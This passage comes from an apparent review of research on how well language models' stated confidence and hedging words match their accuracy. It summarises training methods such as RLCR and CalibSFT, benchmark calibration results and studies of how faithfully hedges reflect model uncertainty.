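The model trained for correctness alone behaved almost exactly as if it claimed 100% confidence every time. A model that always claims 100% confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate and an AUROC of 0.5. This model's error rates were 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other sets, and its ECEs were 0.37 and 0.46. On HotpotQA, training lowered the ECE because the model got more questions right while its confidence stayed very high. On the other sets, accuracy hardly changed and calibration got worse. Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, which matches the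 results on the other sets but not the ECE on HotpotQA.

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On the other datasets, it halved the pretrained model's calibration error, but the remaining gap between stated confidence and accuracy was still large, at 21 points on average. A user could rank those answers by confidence with some success, but could not assume that answers given with 90% confidence would be right 90% of the time.

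Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave a similar but weaker result. RLCR reduced the ECE on mathematics from 0.39 to 0.10, matching the separate judge, but the judge was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). On other subjects, RLCR's ECE was 0.25. The researchers also tried a version in which the model was first trained on 500 worked analyses of uncertainty. This lowered the ECE on other subjects to 0.18, but accuracy there fell to 43.8%, below the pretrained model's 47.8%. Calibration can therefore improve while answers get worse, which a calibration score alone would not show.

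The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the model trained for correctness alone to write one, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Prompting a model to consider its uncertainty is thus a poor substitute for training it to state that uncertainty accurately. Skipping the analysis cut the RLCR model's output by more than half, from 249 tokens per answer to 113, so a developer might accept the slightly worse calibration.

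The researchers also checked whether the stated confidence levels were consistent with each other. If a model gives several incompatible answers to the same question on different attempts, its confidence levels for those answers should add up to no more than 100%. The RLCR model's totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA. They often exceeded 100% on unfamiliar questions, though by less than the totals of the model trained only for correctness. A user who asked again could still get a contradictory answer stated with high confidence.

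### Why models keep stating high numbers

A model can learn to state low confidence only if its training includes cases where low confidence is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, an April 2026 study by Jon-Paul Cacioli, shows what happens when those cases are missing. Cacioli registered his method and success criteria before collecting results. He had the small model Gemma 3 4B answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each and converted the number of right answers to each question into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Fine-tuning was meant to teach the model to state that number after a single attempt.

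To avoid training the model on false answers, Cacioli's plan kept only the questions for which the model's most frequent answer was right. This removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, including nearly all those with low targets, and most of the remaining 1,107 had a target of 95%. The model could do well in training by stating 95% confidence on every question, and it learned to do so. On 1,000 new questions, its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The project should have stopped there under the registered criteria.

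Cacioli then removed the filter and trained the model on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774, better than the 0.701 he got from the spread of the model's token probabilities. When he shuffled the targets among the questions, the AUROC stayed at chance (0.501), so the gain did not come from practice with the format. But the model now gave only two confidence levels, 95% and 5%, in almost equal proportions. Its answers were right 77.1% of the time when it gave 95%, and 22.3% of the time when it gave 5%. The two levels separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the first is about 18 points too high and the second about 17 points too low.

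The two-number pattern probably reflects the training data, since the model had answered 963 of the questions correctly all ten times and 729 incorrectly all ten times. Accuracy on trivia also stayed low, at 49.7%. The successful version needs a fresh test, because Cacioli devised it after seeing the first one fail and ran it on one model with one random seed. The registered failure is easier to interpret, because the filtered data provide a direct explanation.

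Reinforcement learning can run into the same shortage without any filter. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examined three small open reasoning models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of their replies stated a confidence below 50%, and stated confidence was as concentrated at high values for wrong answers as for right ones. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the replies it generates, so one that almost never states "30%" gets almost no training signal that "30%" would have earned a higher reward.

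As a simplified case, suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model can state its confidence as either 95% or 30%. Stating 30% lowers the expected squared error by about 0.42. Training pushes the model towards 30% with a strength equal to this advantage multiplied by the probability of saying "30%" and by the probability of saying "95%". If the model says each half the time, the push is about 0.106. If it says "30%" once in a hundred times, the push is about 0.004, or 25 times weaker, so training corrects the model more slowly when it almost always overstates its confidence.

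Wang and colleagues retested RLCR on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and found that its confidence stayed bunched at a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. During training, calibration error fell but AUROC did not rise, as if the model had merely lowered its usual confidence to match its average accuracy. In the final tests, however, its average AUROC on mathematics was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the original model, so it did learn to rank its answers better, though less well than it could have.

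Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the model's success rate on the question and that answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model gets a question right 40% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 70% and a wrong one 20%, and the average target is still 40%. The researchers then draw equal numbers of examples for each target value, because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1.

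CalibSFT also avoids the dilemma that led Cacioli to use a filter. The model learns confidence from all its answers but learns reasoning only from the right ones, so its training includes examples of low confidence without teaching it to repeat the mistakes. The table gives averages over eight sets of mathematics problems, which is the subject the model was trained on, and eight sets of other questions.

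| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Other questions: ECE | Other questions: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Correctness reward | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Combining CalibSFT with RLCR gave the best calibration and ranking, and slightly higher accuracy than RLCR alone. CalibSFT on its own lowered the calibration error on other questions but made the ranking worse than in the original model. CalibSFT also improved calibration and ranking when used with four other reinforcement-learning methods. Even the best version in the table had an average calibration error of 18 points on questions unlike those in its training.

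### What developers aim for

RLCR, CalibSFT and Cacioli's method were all tested on open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about how the largest developers train their products. OpenAI's Model Spec, a published document on how it wants its models to behave, ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague in their 2026 article because it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Without that, nobody can work out how sure a model should be before it answers.

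The ranking also concerns when to answer, and a model could follow it without ever stating a calibrated percentage. It describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, not whether OpenAI rewards calibration in training. GPT-5-mini declines to answer much more often than o4-mini, which would fit a change in what OpenAI rewards, but test results alone can't establish the cause.

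## How closely stated confidence matches accuracy in current models

Commercial models usually state higher confidence when they are more likely to be right, but their confidence varies less than their accuracy. Their stated confidence is often far too high on hard questions and sometimes too low on easy ones. The size of the error differs widely between models, even those from the same company.

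Early results were mixed. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on human preferences could state well-calibrated confidence. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues' summary, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong and colleagues, 2023) reported that models were often overconfident, though more capable ones tended to be better calibrated. In both studies, results depended heavily on how the prompt asked for confidence.

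### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael and colleagues registered their plan before testing eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% of the answers right. Accuracy rose strongly with stated confidence, so the confidence figures were informative even though they were too high overall.

The error varied greatly between question sets. The table averages the results over the eleven models.

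| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 |
| SAT-EN (reading passages) | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10.5 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25.5 |
| LifeEval (predicting age at death) | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7.2 |
| HaluEval (rating a supplied answer) | 52.1% | 68.9% | +16.8 |

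Models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, was the only one overconfident on all six sets.

The average for the logic puzzles, which come from an entrance test for American law schools, combines two very different groups of models. DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 95% to 97% of the puzzles. The other seven solved 29% to 45%, yet their average confidence ranged from 64% to 90%. GPT-4o, for example, stated 86% confidence and got 36% right, while o3 was underconfident by 15 points. Whether a question is hard therefore depends on the model, and a user often can't tell from the question alone. These results cover only 86 of the original 230 questions, because the researchers kept those to which every model gave a usable reply.

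### How noise can produce the pattern

People show the same pattern when they rate their own answers, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to noise, meaning that confidence is an imperfect signal of accuracy. Noise can produce the pattern without any general tendency to overclaim, as an invented example shows.

Suppose half the questions are hard for a model, which gets 50% of them right, and half are easy, with 90% right. The model can sense how hard a question is, but it misjudges a quarter of the questions in each half. Of the questions that seem easy to it, three-quarters really are, so its chance of being right on one is

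0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%

For questions that seem hard, the chance is

0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 90% = 60%

The model does the best it can with this information and states 80% or 60% accordingly. It is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of its "80%" answers are right and 60% of its "60%" answers are right. Now a researcher sorts the results by true difficulty:

| Questions | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
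|---|---|---|---|
| Hard half | 50% | 65% | +15 |
| Easy half | 90% | 75% | −15 |
| All | 70% | 70% | 0 |

On the hard half, the model's stated confidence is 60% three times out of four and 80% the rest of the time, for an average of 65%. If the researcher had tested it only on hard questions, it would have looked badly overconfident. Average overconfidence therefore depends partly on the choice of questions, and Michael and colleagues accept that this applies to their own nine points. They don't think noise explains everything, because a model may also lack relevant information, with no sign that anything is missing.

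### When the question reveals its difficulty

The noise explanation works best when a model can't easily tell how hard a question is. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to make difficulty easy to judge. Each question gives an American's sex and current age and asks for a guess at the person's age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and narrower margins are clearly harder to hit.

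The researchers calculate the true probability from US Social Security life tables. For a guess *g* and a margin of *r* years, it is

P(within r years) = Σ S(i) × q(i), for every age i from g − r to g + r

where *S(i)* is the chance that the person survives to age *i* and *q(i)* is the chance that someone of that age dies before their next birthday. Even the best possible guesses would fall within the margin only 56.8% of the time on average.

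The models were overconfident with a one-year margin, stating an average probability of 34.2% when the true figure was 9.6%. With a twenty-year margin they were underconfident, stating 80.5% when the true figure was 92.0%. Five models sold as reasoning models were much better calibrated than six ordinary chat models, with a mean expected calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150. Accuracy can't explain the gap, because ten of the eleven models scored between 53% and 55%.

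The researchers also measured how much overconfidence grew as questions got harder. A slope near 0 means that confidence fell in step with the true odds, and a slope near 1 means that it hardly fell. The average slope was 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996. Its stated confidence averaged about 80% and barely changed with the margin. Noise in judging difficulty is a poor explanation for that result, because the question stated the margin explicitly.

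Some models may have done well by recalling the life tables. A language model that judged the replies found strong evidence of specific table values in about 71% of replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of o3's. But it found such evidence in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 replies, and that model still had an ECE of 0.040. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3 showed no strong evidence of recall either, and their ECEs were 0.085 and 0.267. Recall therefore doesn't explain all of the reasoning models' advantage. LifeEval is also an unusual test, because a model can work out the odds of an outside event, which is a different task from judging whether it has remembered a date correctly.

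### Frontier models against a human tester

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested fifteen newer models in 2026 on 200 multiple-choice questions that they keep private, so that the answers can't end up in training data. A quarter of the questions involve picturing physical events, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter are calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer. The rest ask for the exact wording of famous texts, or for facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

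Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five models scored worse than the guessing baseline of 0.1875. A perfectly calibrated model can also score worse than that baseline, so the table includes a fairer comparison, the score each model would get by stating its own overall accuracy on every question.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score if it always stated its own accuracy | ECE |
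|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
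| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the top score. Gemini got more questions right, but Claude improved more on its constant-confidence score, so its ratings better separated right answers from wrong ones. Of the five models that failed the guessing test, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still scored better than they would have by always giving their overall accuracy as their confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 about matched that baseline, and Flash-Lite scored much worse. Flash-Lite's ratings were mostly near 25% or above 80%, and were only weakly related to whether the answer was right. It was one of the newest Google models in the test, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee good calibration.

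The human tester had the lowest ECE of all, but this was one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. The comparison shows only that the best models' calibration is close to that of one careful person on these questions.

Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on the calculations. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence, which seems right for a blind guess. They were correct more often than that, so they were underconfident. ffrench-Constant and colleagues regard this as the safer kind of error.

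### Calibration on questions chosen to defeat models

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions on which models have shown some of the largest calibration errors. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, explain that contributors submitted questions and the organisers considered only those that several leading models failed. The benchmark uses a root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group of answers, averages the squares and takes the square root. Large gaps therefore count for more than they do in the ECE.

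Scale AI runs the benchmark *Humanity's Last Exam* with the Center for AI Safety and publishes a leaderboard of the results. In Scale AI's version last updated on 7 August 2025, the most accurate model got 25.3% of questions right with a calibration error of 50 points, and the lowest calibration error of any model was 34 points. In Scale Labs' later version, updated on 17 September 2026, the highest accuracy was 54.8% and the lowest calibration error was 20 points.

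| Model | Leaderboard or article | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Article, January 2026 | 2.7% | 89 |
| o1 | Article, January 2026 | 8.0% | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Article, January 2026 | 21.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5 | Article, January 2026 | 25.3% | 50 |
| Most accurate model | Leaderboard, September 2026 | 54.8% | 39 |
| Model with the lowest error | Leaderboard, September 2026 | 46.5% | 20 |

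Much of the drop in error could come from models getting more questions right while stating about the same confidence, so it doesn't prove that they have become better at judging their own answers. A model that claimed 94% confidence on every question would have an error of 91 points with GPT-4o's accuracy and 39 points with the 2026 leader's accuracy. The leader's actual error is also 39 points.

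Comparing models of equal accuracy removes this problem. Two models on the 2026 leaderboard got 46.5% and 46.4% right, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51 points. A model's average overconfidence can't exceed its root-mean-square calibration error, so the first model's average confidence was at most about 67%. Some models evidently lower their confidence on questions this hard, while others of similar ability do so much less.

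Mistakes in the answer key may also inflate the errors, since some confident right answers get marked wrong. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* describes a July 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, which suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The benchmark's team partly replicated the finding, and the Center for AI Safety has since released a revised version of the questions.

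### Does reasoning improve calibration?

Reasoning models did better than chat models on LifeEval, but researchers disagree about whether reasoning improves calibration in general. Three studies appear to conflict, largely because they compare different things.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six open reasoning models with non-reasoning versions of the same models, all with about 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of six sets, covering trivia, mathematics and other academic subjects. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC. In the other three, it was better on ECE and Brier score but not on AUROC.

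Higher accuracy did not cause the reasoning models' better calibration scores. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% right and its ordinary counterpart GLM-4 got 64%, but GLM-Z1 had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). The count of 33 may be unreliable, because the paper prints identical results for two different reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, on every question set. This looks like a copying error, and it would affect six of the 36 comparisons.

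To see when the improvement arises, Yoon and colleagues cut the reasoning off at eleven points, from start to end, and had the model state its answer and confidence each time. Reasoning models generally became steadily better calibrated as they reasoned. Ordinary models, which also wrote out steps, showed no such trend and sometimes got worse.

The researchers then edited the reasoning of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and asked for its confidence again. The table shows the results on trivia questions.

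| Reasoning text | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning harmed calibration most, while removing the model's discussion of its confidence had little effect. Calibration therefore seems to benefit mainly from work on the question itself. Without the hedging phrases, the model mostly stated either 95% or 65%. Those numbers were less accurate but separated right answers from wrong ones better. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt included three examples of this kind of reasoning. Making reasoning models reason for longer did not reliably help.

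In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and a Gemini reasoning model. All four were generally overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence when they were wrong. But the study didn't compare them with non-reasoning models, so it can't show that reasoning made them overconfident. The result is compatible with Yoon's finding that reasoning models are better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts, since Yoon's reasoning models also rarely stated less than 55% confidence.

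Mei and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Averaged over all five question sets, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, moving from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose only slightly and the ECE rose by more. The abstract's statement that models become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning is broader than these results support.

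They also looked separately at the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Between low and high effort, calibration error on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude, so a long chain of reasoning can make a model more confident in a wrong answer. But this selection leaves out every question on which the extra reasoning corrected the answer, so the result doesn't measure the overall effect. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then levelled off at 0.121 at high effort.

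*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained differently from the same base. Some were ordinary assistants, some had learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, and some were then trained further with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. On competition mathematics, the ECE was 0.752 for the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model, 0.240 after imitation and 0.183 after reinforcement learning. AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.813 and then to 0.928. Calibration improved similarly on science and logic questions.

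On factual questions, the smaller reasoning models were mostly no better calibrated than the ordinary ones, and often worse. The large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.324 on SimpleQA compared with 0.515 for the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.

Yoon's and Zeng's results on factual questions conflict most directly for Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a pair of models that both teams tested. The difficulty of the questions probably explains much of the conflict.

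| Factual question set | Study | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, reasoning model | ECE, ordinary model | ECE, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Yoon | 71.8% | 72.7% | 0.129 | 0.042 |
| NonambigQA | Yoon | 51.7% | 49.1% | 0.297 | 0.195 |
| FreshQA | Zeng | 35.2% | 36.3% | 0.438 | 0.483 |
| SimpleQA | Zeng | 5.3% | 7.3% | 0.623 | 0.702 |

Reasoning improved calibration when the model got about half the answers or more right, and worsened it when the model got few right. A model with relevant knowledge can use reasoning to check its answer, but without that knowledge, it may only elaborate on a guess. The studies also used different prompts. Yoon's models were told to reason about their confidence and chose from ten labelled ranges, while Zeng's gave a percentage. But Yoon's reasoning model kept most of its advantage when the researchers removed the reasoning about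 confidence, so the prompt probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

Zeng and colleagues also suggest that reasoning training makes a model less able to recognize questions it can't answer. Across the two factual sets, the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model left 2,492 questions unanswered, compared with 76 after imitation and 63 after reinforcement learning. This drop is weak evidence, because the prompt asked every model for its "best guess", and a model that follows this instruction shouldn't decline. The confidence attached to the extra answers is stronger evidence. Among questions that the ordinary model had declined, the two reasoning models got less than 4% right, with calibration errors of about 0.72 and 0.65, so on average their stated confidence was far too high.

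This may not apply to all reasoning models. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI study in which o1, a reasoning model, was better calibrated than GPT-4o on factual questions and more often declined to answer.

### Declining to answer

A model can also express uncertainty by not answering. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports a "hallucination rate", which it defines as

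wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so a low rate means that when a model fails to answer correctly, it usually holds back instead of giving a wrong answer. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

Argon's 4% hallucination rate needs to be read together with its accuracy, because it is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, not among all the answers it gave. If a model with that rate answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, it gives wrong answers to two of the other 50, so about 4% of its 52 attempted answers are wrong. If it answers only 10 correctly, it gives between three and four wrong answers to the other 90, so about 26% of its attempted answers are wrong.

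Artificial Analysis combines the two in a net score that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, with zero meaning equal numbers of each. This description implies that the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. If so, Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, got about 22% wrong and declined or partly answered about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. On the same assumption, that score and its hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong and declined or partly answered the rest.

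Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but about 93% of Carbon's attempted answers were right, compared with about 76% of Fable's. Users might prefer Fable if they can check its answers and Carbon if they can't. Argon was outside the top three on net score, which implies that it got no more than about half the questions right. Its hallucination rate was very low, but it also declined to answer many questions.

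The newest models hallucinate at low rates, which is good evidence that they are cautious on factual questions but doesn't show how to interpret the confidence percentages they state.

### When the number is informative

Stated confidence best separates right answers from wrong ones on tasks where a model can check its work. In Zeng's tests, DeepSeek-R1's AUROC was 0.94 on competition mathematics and 0.91 on logic problems, but 0.71 on SimpleQA and 0.66 on SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions. High confidence after a calculation therefore deserves more weight than high confidence in an obscure fact. On questions so hard that a model gets most of them wrong, its stated confidence may hardly drop. High confidence is usually safe to trust on questions the model nearly always gets right, but it adds little information there.

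Good calibration in one model is weak evidence that its successor will be well calibrated. In HaluEval, Michael and colleagues showed models question-and-answer pairs, about half of them with deliberately false answers. The prompt presented each answer as the model's own and asked how likely it was to be right. o3's average confidence was 54%, close to the 52% of answers that were right, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.02. Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 60%, but Claude Sonnet 4, the later model from the same company, averaged 96%, with an ECE of 0.45.

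The format of the question can also affect how closely confidence matches accuracy. Unlike an open question, multiple-choice options sometimes give a model a clue that it has made a mistake. Yoon and colleagues noticed that ordinary models tended to give 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they had to pick the closest one.

Zeng and colleagues also compared asking for confidence in the same turn as the answer with asking in a second turn, as a user does with "How confident are you?" On SimpleQA, asking in a second turn lowered calibration error for all three ordinary models but raised it for all five reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1's error rose from 0.324 to 0.551. The researchers did not establish why. One possibility is that the software discarded the model's reasoning between turns, along with any doubts in it, leaving only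 a short, confident answer to assess.

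## Hedging words and how readers take them

In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) found that asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways to check an answer. Most readers instead go by the wording, such as "probably", "I believe" or a flat statement. Such wording helps only if it reflects the model's own uncertainty and readers interpret it correctly.

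### Comparing the wording with the model's uncertainty

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a measure that several later studies build on. It splits a reply into separate claims and gives each claim two scores between 0 and 1. *Decisiveness* is how likely a reader would think the claim is, judging only by the wording. *Internal confidence* comes from asking the model the same question 20 more times and taking the share of new answers that don't contradict the claim. A second language model does the scoring. The faithfulness of the reply is then

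faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

In the paper's example, a model replies that Barack Obama is an American politician and adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." Suppose the first claim scores 1 for both decisiveness and internal confidence. The second scores 0.5 for decisiveness and 0.9 for internal confidence, because 18 of the 20 repeated answers agree with it. The gaps between the two scores are 0 for the first claim and 0.4 for the second, so the reply's faithfulness is 1 minus their average, or 0.8. The hedge lowers the score because the model would have given 1961 nearly every time.

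This score ignores whether answers are true, so a model that flatly gives the same wrong date every time is perfectly faithful. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) defend that choice in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. If wording were faithful, "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, which is easier to get right than whether the answer is true. They also argue that hedging loses fewer right answers than declining to answer. In their simulation, a model gets 25% of its answers wrong and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining, it has to withhold 52% of its right answers, which the user would still see if the model hedged instead.

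The 2024 study tested five Gemini and GPT models on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, none of them hedged, even when their repeated answers disagreed. To compare models fairly, the researchers averaged faithfulness evenly across the range of internal confidence, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. The five models scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt told them to hedge if unsure, the best score was 0.70, and decisiveness was still only weakly related to internal confidence. A model that worded every answer as if it were half sure would score higher, at 0.75, because 0.5 is never far from any value on the scale.

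*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. Faithfulness was again poor by default, and a general instruction to express uncertainty helped only slightly. Prompting the model to reflect on its own confidence improved faithfulness by up to 61%. The researchers also found that the 2024 method of scoring decisiveness had a correlation of only 0.21 with people's ratings of hedges, and they replaced it with one that reached 0.67. This casts some doubt on the 2024 scores for prompted hedges, but not on the finding that models didn't hedge unless told to.

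### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

If a model uses "perhaps" consistently, a user could learn what it means by the word, even if people use it differently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, then calculated the average internal confidence of the sentences containing each hedge.

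Those averages differed from the model's internal confidence in a sentence by 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same task, depending on the model, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other tasks. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a reader who had learned what its "likely" meant on one kind of question could be off by a quarter of the scale on another.

The order of the hedges, from least to most confident, was more consistent across tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.68 or higher for most models. But much of that correlation came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences, so for most of the models, the presence of a hedge is more informative than the choice of hedge. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

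### Phrases, scores and token probabilities

A numerical score avoids the vagueness of a phrase, but it can fail to match the model's internal signals. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 open models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. On eight tasks with fixed options, they compared the ratings with the probability the model had assigned to the option it chose. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135.

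One reason is that many models gave nearly the same high score every time, so the study calls stated confidence a "lossy channel". Models trained as assistants had a higher calibration error than their pretrained versions (0.287 against 0.191). Adding criticism, approval or even irrelevant text to the prompt raised the stated scores and weakened their link to the token probabilities. A weak link to token probabilities doesn't prove a weak link to correctness, because token probabilities are an imperfect guide to correctness.

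A small experiment in the same paper compared phrases with numbers. GPT-4.1 nano answered each question 16 times, and a simple majority vote over those answers was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by one of three confidence phrases, from "Very confident" to "Uncertain", raised this to 75.3%, and weighting by a confidence score from 0 to 10 raised it to 78.3%. This is weak evidence because it comes from only one model, but it fits the idea that a finer scale preserves more of whatever information the model's stated confidence carries.

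### Hesitation in reasoning text

Reasoning models often produce text full of second thoughts, which a user may take as a sign of doubt. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these second thoughts signal doubt by comparing two small assistants with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1.

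On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of Qwen2.5-7B's text fell from 0.96 to 0.58 after this training, but its internal confidence changed much less. An estimate based on token probabilities fell from 0.91 to 0.82, and one that also used the model's activations rose from 0.91 to 0.93. Because the model learned by imitation, it may have picked up the hesitant style without the doubt that prompted it in the original. Prompts that had improved faithfulness in ordinary models made almost no difference to the reasoning models.

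Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers estimate the model's internal confidence, which is a weakness of the measure. Gani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between decisiveness and internal confidence when they estimated confidence from token probabilities, but only 0.10 when they estimated it by having the model redo each step. The model may have no single internal level of uncertainty for its wording to match.

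### What readers think the model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) reports a study in which 301 participants each read a model's replies to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They saw no confidence figures. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia. The researchers measured the models' own confidence using token probabilities, including P(True) for the trivia. They chose questions from across the models' confidence range, so the models got only 50% to 63% right.

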